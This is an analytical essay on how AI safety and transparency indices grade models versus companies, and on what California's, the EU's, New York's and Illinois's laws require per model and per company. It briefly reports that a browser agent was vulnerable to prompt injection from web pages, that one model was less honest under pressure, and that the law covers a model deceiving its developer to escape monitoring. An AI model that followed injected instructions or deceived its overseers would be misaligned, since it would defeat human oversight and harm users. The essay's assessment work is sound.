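| Meta | Llama 4 | Muse Spark |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1 for risk assessment |
| DeepSeek | R1 | V4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 Max |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Large 3 |

Some of these flagships are model families, such as Claude 4, which includes Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If a grade covers the whole family, a fact disclosed about either model could earn the point, which makes the grade more generous than one for a single model.

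The choice can also determine whether a company earns a particular point. Mistral offers Medium 3 only through an API, so it couldn't earn the Stanford index's point for open weights, even if it released the weights of its other models.

A company's flagship is not always its most dangerous model. When the Future of Life Institute graded Opus 4.7, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only under tight restrictions. According to the institute's grading sheet, Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview on both tests of biological sequence modeling, which bear on the risk of novel weapons. The sheet also includes the fact that Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Anthropic's risk assessment grade therefore covers a model that the company had tried to make less dangerous.

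Opus 4.7 was probably still the right model to grade for someone who uses Claude every day, but Mythos Preview would have been better for someone worried about the most severe risks.

### Grades that mix models and companies

The AI Safety Index's unit of assessment varies by domain. For risk assessment, the panel judges the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. Four of the nine indicators on current harms are external benchmarks, also run on flagship models. In the governance domain, the panel judges the company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated employees who raised concerns.

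The choice of flagship therefore mainly affects two of the six domain scores, so a poor choice has a limited effect on the overall grade. If a different flagship lowered a company's risk assessment grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.17, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. For the same reason, the overall grade is a poor guide to how well a company documented any particular model.

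Wan and colleagues deliberately assess both models and companies. They argue that companies make the core decisions that shape AI, so measuring only the technology leaves out something important. In 2025 they added indicators on how a company organises the staff who build and deploy its models, who reviews important issues before release, and what it has promised governments.

That is a good reason to grade companies, but an index could still publish two scores, one for the indicators about the model and one for those about the company. A new model would then change only the first score, unless the company also changed its policies.

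### AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims

Zach Stein-Perlman runs two easily confused projects, which he announced in his newsletter *AI Lab Watch* in May 2025. A new safety scorecard, also called AI Lab Watch, gives each company percentages for its safety practices. A separate website, AI Safety Claims, examines what companies conclude from their tests for dangerous capabilities.

AI Lab Watch grades companies. Stein-Perlman (2025) describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and stands by his written comments more than the numbers.

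AI Safety Claims starts with individual models. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman says he read the most recent model card from each company, but used Claude 3.7's instead of Claude 4's. He then asked whether the results supported the company's conclusion. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its models didn't meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of its four biology tests. The post makes criticisms like this one but gives no scores.

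Even this project couldn't always grade individual models. At the time, xAI ran no tests for dangerous capabilities, so Stein-Perlman could only criticize the company for that and for missing its own deadline to update its safety policy. For Meta, he relied on the record of its cyber tests. Other researchers had raised a score on one of them from 5% to 100% by letting the model reason step by step and use tools. Meta later acknowledged that leaving these out was a limitation but used the same method again.

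The two projects can lead to different conclusions about the same company. A company could have sensible policies and still draw an unsupported conclusion from its latest tests, or test one model very well while its policies got weaker. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman doubts that test results much affect companies' decisions about safeguards or release. If he is right, a complete model card is weak evidence of how the company will act, and a separate assessment of its conduct becomes more important.

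According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated both projects in September 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out.

### Grading products

An AI agent is software in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Its safety depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as the model. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They included only information about the agent itself, so a product got no credit for the system card of the model inside it.

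Staufer and colleagues didn't turn their results into scores. Eight of the 45 fields they recorded for each agent concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 fields across the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%.

| Kind of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
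| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper's main findings and discussion both list these four, but one passage includes only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The other 26 agents (87%) had no such card. Staufer and colleagues write that most of the chat agents rely on documentation for the underlying model, but they don't give an exact number. They also count seven agents covered by system cards on subjects such as catastrophic risk and misuse. If those seven include the four agents with their own cards, the other three depend on a card written for a model. Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a reader could often look up the model's card even when the product's maker has published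 nothing.

That card would leave out a lot about a product like Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks with very little human involvement. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet. In 2025, security researchers showed that it was vulnerable to prompt injection from malicious web pages. A card for the underlying model could show how well it resists such attacks in general, but not how Comet handles web pages or what Comet allows the model to do next.

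Even a product can be too broad a unit to grade. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI models. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, a grade for Breeze covers the platform but not the agents that customers build with it. Staufer and colleagues partly addressed this by recording the most capable version that a user could easily set up.

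### When can one model use another's evidence?

Few developers repeat every test for every model, so anyone grading individual models needs a rule for when information about an earlier model counts toward a later one. The safest rule depends on the kind of information.

| Information | Allow carry-over if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities without safeguards | The weights are the same, or published tests show that the new model is no more capable | Require new tests |
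| Refusals, honesty and other behavior | The weights and standing instructions are the same | Require new tests |
| Strength of safeguards | The model and its safeguards are the same | Require new tests |
| Overall risk | The users and their access are also the same | Require a new assessment |
| Test method | The developer confirms that it used the same method | Require a new description |
| Company policy | The policy applies to both models | Give no credit |

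Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show why identical weights are not always enough to justify a shared grade. Anthropic released both in June 2026 as two configurations of one model, with a single system card. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, programs that detect risky requests. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic notes in the card which of the two it tested.

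Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, applies the alignment results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 because they are the same underlying model. This is reasonable for most requests. A grader could also accept the Mythos 5 cyber scores as evidence of what the weights can do.

But those scores don't describe what a Fable 5 user gets. If a classifier detects a risky cyber request in one of Claude's apps, the app sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, far behind Mythos 5 on tests such as exploit development. The API doesn't make this switch by default, so Fable 5 can behave differently there than in the apps.

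Wider access also changes the risk. Anthropic writes that making Fable 5 generally available created new ways for harm to occur, and the card has sections on the risk that a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. An assessment that covered only the trusted partners' access would have missed some of these risks, even though the weights were the same.

Safeguards can change without a new model. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The new safeguard sends those requests to an Opus model. A grader using the original card would have assessed an outdated safeguard, even though the model's weights had not changed.

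A small change in version number doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. Anthropic published a full new system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and it was less honest under pressure. A grader who carried over the older results would have missed both changes. The safety instructions on Claude's website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, so results also depend on the instructions a model is given.

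Some information about Fable 5 also applies to Fable 5.1. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards, so a reader can rely on the old description of them, although the new model could respond differently to attempts to get round them. The cyber safeguards are different, because Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. A grader can accept the older report's explanation of how Google chose biological threats if Google used the same approach again. The grader should give credit for the older report's test scores only if Google also shows that the new model is no more capable on those tests.

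If a model scores below a danger threshold and a newer model scores no higher on the same test under the same conditions, the newer model must also be below the threshold. A grader can therefore accept a detailed report on the older model, as long as the developer publishes the comparison. But a safe result for an older model is little evidence that a stronger successor is safe.

The limit also depends on how hard the testers tried. Stein-Perlman gives an example in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the version before it. METR had previously got 51% from that earlier version, 30 points more than Anthropic did, while Anthropic's scores for the two models differed by only 3 points. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences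 in infrastructure, but a grader would still have little reason to treat 24% as the limit of the newer model's ability.

A developer may publish only a short card for a smaller model and rely on tests of a larger one. That can be enough for dangerous abilities if the developer shows that the smaller model is weaker on the relevant tests. It isn't enough for behavior, because a less capable model may behave better or worse than a more capable one. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, its most capable model, misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 but less than Claude Sonnet 5.

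Most indices leave out models used only inside the company. Staufer and colleagues considered only products available to the public. The Future of Life Institute limits its indicator on dangerous capability tests to models released outside the company, because companies disclose too little about internal use. However, it also asks how companies monitor and control models during internal use and counts the answers in another domain, so an internal model can affect the company's grade without receiving its own.

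A company-level indicator for internal models seems the best available compromise. A grader usually doesn't know which internal models exist, and can't assume that a stronger model's risks stay within the limits found in tests of a public one. But the indicator can cover whether the company uses more capable models internally and what tests it runs before doing so. Without it, a company could avoid scrutiny by keeping its most dangerous model unreleased.

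### Turning model scores into a company score

A grader who has scored several models may still want one figure for the company. Suppose a rubric has n indicators and the company has M models. Let x(m, i) be 1 if the admitted documents contain adequate information about model m on indicator i, and 0 if they don't. The completeness of model m is

C(m) = [x(m, 1) + x(m, 2) + … + x(m, n)] / n

There are at least four ways to combine these scores.

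| Method | Company score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | C(f), where f is the flagship | How well has the company documented its main model? |
| Mean | [C(1) + … + C(M)] / M | How much can a reader expect to find about a model chosen at random? |
| Minimum | The lowest of C(1), …, C(M) | How little might a reader find about one of its models? |
| Union | The share of indicators for which x(m, i) = 1 for at least one model | How much has the company disclosed about any of its models? |

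The minimum can't be higher than the mean, and the mean can't be higher than the union. The flagship score can be anywhere between the minimum and the union. This range can be wide. If a company discloses information on half of the indicators for one model and on the other half for a second model, the mean is 50% and the union is 100%.

The union can describe a model that doesn't exist, much as Stelling and colleagues' best-practice score describes no real company. Within one company, the union still shows what the company is able to publish. If it is much higher than the minimum, the company could improve a neglected model's documentation by doing what it has already done for other models.

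These methods also reward different behavior. If a company releases a new model with almost no documentation, the mean will usually fall, and the minimum may too. The flagship score stays the same unless the new model becomes the flagship. The union can't fall, so it favors companies with many models and gives them no reason to document each one. With the minimum, one old model with a short card can determine the whole score, so a company might withdraw that model instead of documenting it, or avoid mentioning an internal one.

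A grader who averages model grades also has to decide what counts as a separate model. Treating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate models counts their shared card twice. Weighting each model by its share of use would reduce this problem and better reflect what a typical user can find. But Wan and colleagues found that usage data is among the information companies are least willing to disclose, so an outside grader would usually have to guess the weights.

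The carry-over rule can matter more than the choice of formula. If a rubric allows unlimited carry-over, information about one of a company's models earns credit for all of them. Every model then gets the same score, so the flagship score, mean and minimum all equal the union. A grader who claims to grade individual models but accepts any evidence from the same company is therefore reporting the union.

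A company-level indicator, such as whether the company has a whistleblowing policy, earns the same credit for every model from that company. The more of these indicators a rubric contains, the less the scores of one company's models can differ. If 8 of 20 equally weighted indicators are about the company, two of its models can differ by at most 60 percentage points.

The flagship score and the minimum work well together for comparing companies if the grader scores company-level indicators separately and lists the models included. The flagship score is easy to understand, and the minimum makes it harder for a company to do well by documenting one model carefully and neglecting the rest. Someone choosing a particular model should use that model's own score, even if the company's score is higher.

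## What do the new laws require per model and per company?

Legislators have faced the same choice as graders, between models and companies, and have mostly covered both by requiring separate documents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires one document about how a company manages severe risks and another about each model it releases. The European Union requires a similar pair of documents, and New York and Illinois have copied California's requirements with a few additions. The laws differ most in how much detail the documents need and who can read them.

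### California's framework and transparency report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has further rules for large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

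A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, a formerly voluntary commitment that is now enforceable.

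The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the company deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

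A system card can serve as this report, because a developer complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The clause treats the seven basic items and the four summaries separately, so a company could probably list the languages on a product page and put the summaries in a system card. It is less clear whether it could spread the four summaries over several documents, or just link to them.

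A company partly decides when a modified model needs a new report, because its framework must explain how the company determines that a change is substantial. For example, when Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after release, whether the model needed a new report would have depended partly on Anthropic's definition of a substantial change. A fine-tuned version of a large model counts as a frontier model because the computing total includes the original training run, but a small model trained from scratch may not count, even if a very large company built it.

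A restricted release can also count as deployment. The definition covers making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Claude Mythos Preview would probably have needed a report if Anthropic's partners were using it for their own work. A model used only by the company's staff does not need a report.

For models used internally, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. A grader who finds nothing about a company's internal models therefore can't tell whether the state has received a summary.

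Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, while the public gets only anonymized information once a year, starting in 2027. The definition is narrow, with most categories involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke this. It isn't clear that the July attack on Hugging Face fits any of these categories, although OpenAI published a long technical report about it.

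A large developer that fails to publish a required document can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It would risk that penalty if it released a model now and published the card weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven basic items, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

### The EU's framework and Model Report

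The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other appropriate methods. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

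The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides information between a company-wide Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. In the framework, a company describes how it assesses and limits risk, which risks it considers acceptable, and when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Once it has a model on the market, the company must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and the assessment must cover any cases where it failed to follow its own rules.

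The Model Report is due before a model goes on the market and must contain far more detail than California's summaries. The company must justify why the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risk, explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These requirements would largely fill the three gaps that Reed and colleagues found in every model report they graded.

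However, this report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Companies must give it both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in the Model Report. They can send a public link or use a secure channel.

The public should expect summaries of companies' frameworks and Model Reports. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, includes a commitment to publish both summaries. The August 2025 version added "as necessary" to this commitment. A company could therefore write an excellent Model Report and get almost no credit for it from a grader who works from public documents.

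#### When one report can cover several models

A company may write one Model Report for several models if its work on one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". Similarity or convenience alone would not meet this condition. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would easily meet it because Anthropic tested them as two configurations of one model, but models that a company tested separately might not.

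The company can also refer to information it has already given the AI Office, and it need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If it wants to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, it has to justify that in the report. This is close to the carry-over rule that makes most sense for grading, which lets developers rely on older evidence if they show the comparison. But unlike US securities rules, the clause on references doesn't require the company to cite an exact section or page.

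The EU also has a different rule for what counts as a separate model. METR's template quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle starts with its main pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, and everything the company later develops from that run is the same model. If a company releases versions 5 and 5.1 from one run, the EU treats 5.1 as a change to an existing model, while California could require a separate transparency report for it. Companies don't always disclose which releases share a run, so an outside grader often couldn't apply the EU definition.

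#### When a report needs an update

A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. The reason could be an incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a much better way of testing it. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before the changed version goes on sale. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities and behavior haven't changed, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

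California has no comparable rule for a model that stays the same. Suppose researchers develop a harder virology test after a model's release and show that the model is more capable than its developer thought. The developer might have to update its Model Report in Europe, but not its transparency report in California.

The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) adds a third kind of document, model documentation. Any company that offers a general-purpose model keeps this documentation, whether or not the model poses systemic risk, and gives relevant information to businesses that want to build on the model.

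### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its rules on the framework and the transparency report, including the clause on system cards, are almost word for word the same as California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). One difference is that New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten framework subjects. California's text lacks those two words, so a framework that meets California's rules might be too vague for New York.

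New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. This would be useful to a regulator but would score very low on a safety rubric. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can make rules, so the required documents could change.

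Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

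The audit is of the company, but it covers the transparency reports for individual models as well as the framework. It also covers whether the company followed its framework, which graders usually can't tell from the company's own documents. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should make automated grading, like the AI Transparency Atlas's, more reliable.

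Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no separate date for the transparency report, so that duty seems to begin in 2027.

The two law firms disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate for the two main public documents, because one framework and one system card could satisfy all three states. The laws differ mostly in the filings, audits and deadlines that accompany those documents.

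| Law | Document | Unit | Trigger for an update | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework | Company | Yearly review; material change | Public, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, which can be part of a system card | Each new or substantially modified model | Deployment | Public, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Summary of internal-use assessments | Company's internally used models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State only |
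| EU Code | Safety and Security Framework | Company | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if it may be inadequate | AI Office in full; public summaries as necessary |
| EU Code | Model Report | One model, or several whose assessments depend on each other | Justification undermined; every six months for the most capable models | AI Office in full; public summaries as necessary |
| New York RAISE Act | California's documents plus a disclosure statement | Company | Every two years; change of ownership or other material change | Statement filed with the state |
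| Illinois SB 315 | California's documents plus an audit report | Company | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement | Company | Yearly; change of ownership or other material change | Filed with the state |

### How developers have complied

Anthropic published its separate Frontier Compliance Framework the month before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI has a compliance framework too. Google has none, so a grader would look to its Frontier Safety Framework for the same information.

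A separate compliance framework lets a company keep its legal duties apart from its wider ambitions. If that framework is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic's frequent changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily trigger the 30-day rule. But the policy's promises would then be harder to enforce, and enforcement would rely mainly on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

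Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but a rubric that followed the law might have to grade the compliance framework instead. Readers would then learn more about what Anthropic must do and less about what it says it intends to do.

Developers can add the legally required information about each model to the system cards they already publish. The Opus 5.5 system card covers tests under both of Anthropic's frameworks, so it can serve both customers and regulators. OpenAI published its GPT-6.1 Terra information as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. SB 53 allows this if the addendum contained the required summaries and appeared by the time of release.

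A company could also publish a page of links to its existing documents. OpenAI did something similar when it answered the OECD's voluntary questionnaire partly by linking to its system cards. Such a page could help readers find scattered documents, but it wouldn't satisfy SB 53 if the required summaries didn't exist or covered the wrong model.

METR's template shows how a company could instead cover both the EU Code and SB 53 in one framework. Labels show which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. If companies kept those labels in the published version, graders could see at once where a company had gone beyond its legal duties. METR warns that the template may not be fully compliant and doesn't believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

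### Should a rubric copy the legal list?

With the legal list, graders would look for the same documents from every large company. California's deadline also provides a cut-off, since the transparency report is due by the time a model is deployed. A grader could record what was public on that day and score later additions separately.

But the laws sometimes differ on where information belongs. Under California's law, a company's framework describes how it protects unreleased weights. Under the EU Code, the Model Report describes the company's security measures. Graders would therefore look for security information in a company-level document if their rubric followed California's law, and in a model-level document if it followed the EU Code. OpenAI's Astra card is closer to the EU's approach, and Anthropic's risk reports are closer to California's.

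The content California requires is also thin. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and called the system "foundational but limited". The transparency report need only contain summaries, so a company could probably comply without disclosing how many questions a test had or how well people did on it. The catastrophic risks the law covers are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They do not include bias, privacy or hallucinations, although developers have covered some of these subjects in system cards for years.

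A grader who turned each of SB 53's public requirements into one indicator would have 21, with ten for the framework, seven for the basic items and four for the summaries.

| Developer that publishes exactly what SB 53 requires | Indicators satisfied | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Smaller frontier developer | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Developer whose models are all below the computing threshold | 0 of 21 | 0% |

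All three developers obeyed the law. The third developer could still have built a model with dangerous abilities, since better training methods can produce more capable models with less computing power. Every large company that did the legal minimum would get 100%, so the rubric couldn't show which of them had explained its tests well. A third of the points would be for facts such as the release date and the company's website.

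If the grade is supposed to measure what people can find out, missing information should count as missing whatever the reason. A note beside the score could explain that the company had no legal duty to publish it. Leaving out indicators that don't legally apply would give the smaller developer 7 out of 7, and a reader could mistake it for a company that had published a full risk assessment.

Graders would do better to use the laws' division between company and model but set their own standard for the content of disclosures. They would grade framework indicators per company and test results per model, even if both appeared in one file. For test results, the EU's requirements for Model Reports are a better starting point than California's. Companies that follow the Code already have to record this information for the AI Office, so publishing more of it should take little extra work.

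Companies would still have good reasons to withhold some safety information, such as details that could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 is a useful model because it requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A grader could record such an item as "withheld with a reason". The item would earn no credit for completeness, but readers could distinguish it from a test the company never mentioned.

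## How far does a company's standing move when the rules change?

xAI is level with Anthropic in one index and near the bottom of two others. In the paper on the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues report that both companies meet about 80% of their documentation requirements. In Stanford's 2025 index, xAI gets 14 points out of 100 and shares last place with Midjourney. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026 it gets an F, with a score of 0.65 out of 4.3.

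The table adds Meta, Google and OpenAI, along with SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks. On the Atlas website, Mamirov and colleagues score each model on eight sections. The totals below are weighted sums of those scores, except Anthropic's, which is the company average from the paper.

| | AI Transparency Atlas | Stanford index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Paper of December 2025 | Flagships of May 2025, published December 2025 | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 2025 |
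| Admitted documents | Anything public | The company's own documents, or a report it wrote for the index | Anything public, plus survey answers | Safety framework only |
| xAI | 75.5 of 100 (Grok 3) | 14 of 100 (Grok 3) | F, 0.65 (Grok 4.1 for risk assessment) | 16% |
| Anthropic | About 80 (company average) | 46 (Claude 4) | C+, 2.66 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 34% |
| Meta | 77.5 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 31 (Llama 4) | D+, 1.32 (Muse Spark) | 21% |
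| Google | 68 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 41 (Gemini 2.5) | C, 2.01 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 20% |
| OpenAI | 87 (GPT-5) | 35 (o3) | C, 2.28 (GPT-5.5) | 33% |

The document rules can't be the main reason xAI's standing varies so much. The Atlas and the AI Safety Index both accept almost anything public, yet xAI does well in the first and fails the second. Stanford's graders used a narrower set of documents and also put xAI near the bottom. xAI's 0.65 in the AI Safety Index is 15% of the maximum, close to its 14% in the Stanford index, but this is a coincidence. The AI Safety Index also grades harms and governance, which the Stanford index mostly doesn't.

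A company's score depends a lot on which of its models is graded. On the Atlas website, which applies the same rules to every model, Grok 3 scores 75.5 and Grok 4 scores 93.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 68 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 86. For both companies, the newer model scores 18 points higher.

A company's standing also depends on when it is graded. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the earlier edition, so most of the rules stayed the same, but it added indicators on serious incidents and military use to a domain that xAI failed. The companies' disclosures changed as well. xAI stopped answering the company survey, while Meta published a long safety report for Muse Spark after releasing no technical report for Llama 4, according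 to Stanford HAI. It's therefore hard to tell how much of each company's move came from its own conduct and how much from the new indicators.

Despite their different rules, the Stanford index, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI all rank Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies, and differ only on the order of the other three. This agreement means slightly less than it seems to, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of the AI Safety Index's six domains.

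The Atlas is the exception. Three of its models are also flagships in the Stanford index, but the Atlas ranks Google below Meta and xAI, while the Stanford index ranks it above both.

### How much of xAI's gap comes from the questions?

Both the Atlas and the Stanford index grade Grok 3, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between 75.5 and 14. Some of the difference comes from 24 indicators in Stanford's index on subjects that the Atlas leaves out, such as how many people use the model, how the company monitors it after release and how much it cost to build. xAI earned no points on these indicators. Without them, its score would be 14 out of 76, or 18%.

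The Atlas allots 21 points to a model's basic details and its inputs and outputs, and Grok 3 got 19.5 of them. Without this part of the rubric, Grok 3 would score 56 out of 79, or 71%.

Together, these two adjustments reduce the gap from 61.5 points to about 52.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because Stanford's graders also ask about some of the basic details, such as the model's architecture.

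The Atlas's weights make little difference either. Each item on the website earns all its points or none, so Grok 3's section scores are possible only if it satisfied between 24 and 27 of the 36 items. If every item had the same weight, it would score 67% to 75%.

Most of the gap is therefore within subjects that both rubrics cover. The next table matches them as closely as the published scores allow.

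| Subject | Grok 3 in the Atlas | Grok 3 in the Stanford index |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Training data | 9 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards built into the model | 40 of 49 | 0 of 10 |
| Intended use, or rules on use and model behavior | 5 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Usage, effects on society and monitoring after release | Not covered | 0 of 19 |

The gap is even wider on risks and safeguards than overall, at 82% to 0%. Under Stanford's rules, xAI does better in only one row, on how the model should behave, where it earned three of the four points, as many as OpenAI and Google. xAI also does relatively well on this subject in the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute credits it with publishing some of its system prompts, the standing instructions for its models.

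The wording of the questions explains part of the remaining difference. Stanford's index gives a single point for disclosing a model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so a company that keeps the size secret doesn't get the point, however well it describes the rest. The Atlas scores inputs and outputs as separate items, and each of the eight models on the website's first page gets full marks for them.

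But some of Stanford's questions are easy. One asks only whether the company disclosed which risks it considered when developing the model. Wan and colleagues report that nine of the 13 companies earned that point and xAI did not. Stanford HAI writes that xAI shares no information at all about the risks of its models. Yet on the Atlas website, Grok 3 has full marks for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy. These findings are very hard to reconcile if both groups looked at the same documents.

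The two groups may not have graded xAI on the same documents. Wan and colleagues prepared their report on xAI in May and June 2025. In November, xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1, which Mamirov and colleagues describe as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous knowledge and training data. If Mamirov and colleagues' software credited Grok 3 with information from that card, this carry-over between models would explain much of the gap. The website doesn't show the passages behind its marks, so readers can't check whether this happened.

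#### Would different weights have helped xAI?

Giving some of Stanford's 100 indicators more weight than others, as another grader reasonably might, would hardly help xAI catch up with Anthropic. Wan and colleagues report that the two companies got the same mark on 64 indicators, so they differ on 36. Anthropic is 32 points ahead, so it must have earned 34 of those points and xAI only 2, one of them for naming the provider of its computing power. To put xAI level, a grader would have to give those 2 indicators as much total weight as the other 34.

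The same calculation works for the other companies.

| Company | Total score | Points on risks and safeguards (of 10) | Points it earned and xAI didn't | Points xAI earned and it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 34 | 2 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 26 | 5 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 21 | 4 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | | |

The middle of the ranking is much easier to change. Google leads OpenAI by 6 points in the full index, but OpenAI leads by 4 on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards. If only those ten counted, the five companies would finish in the same order as in the AI Safety Index, except that Anthropic and OpenAI would tie. So the number of questions each index includes about training data and other subjects could easily explain why the two indices rank Google and OpenAI differently.

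Google probably also lost a point because of timing. One of Stanford's risk indicators gives credit only if the company tested the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. A grader who required only that the results be public by the end of the year could have given Google credit.

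#### Why xAI failed the AI Safety Index

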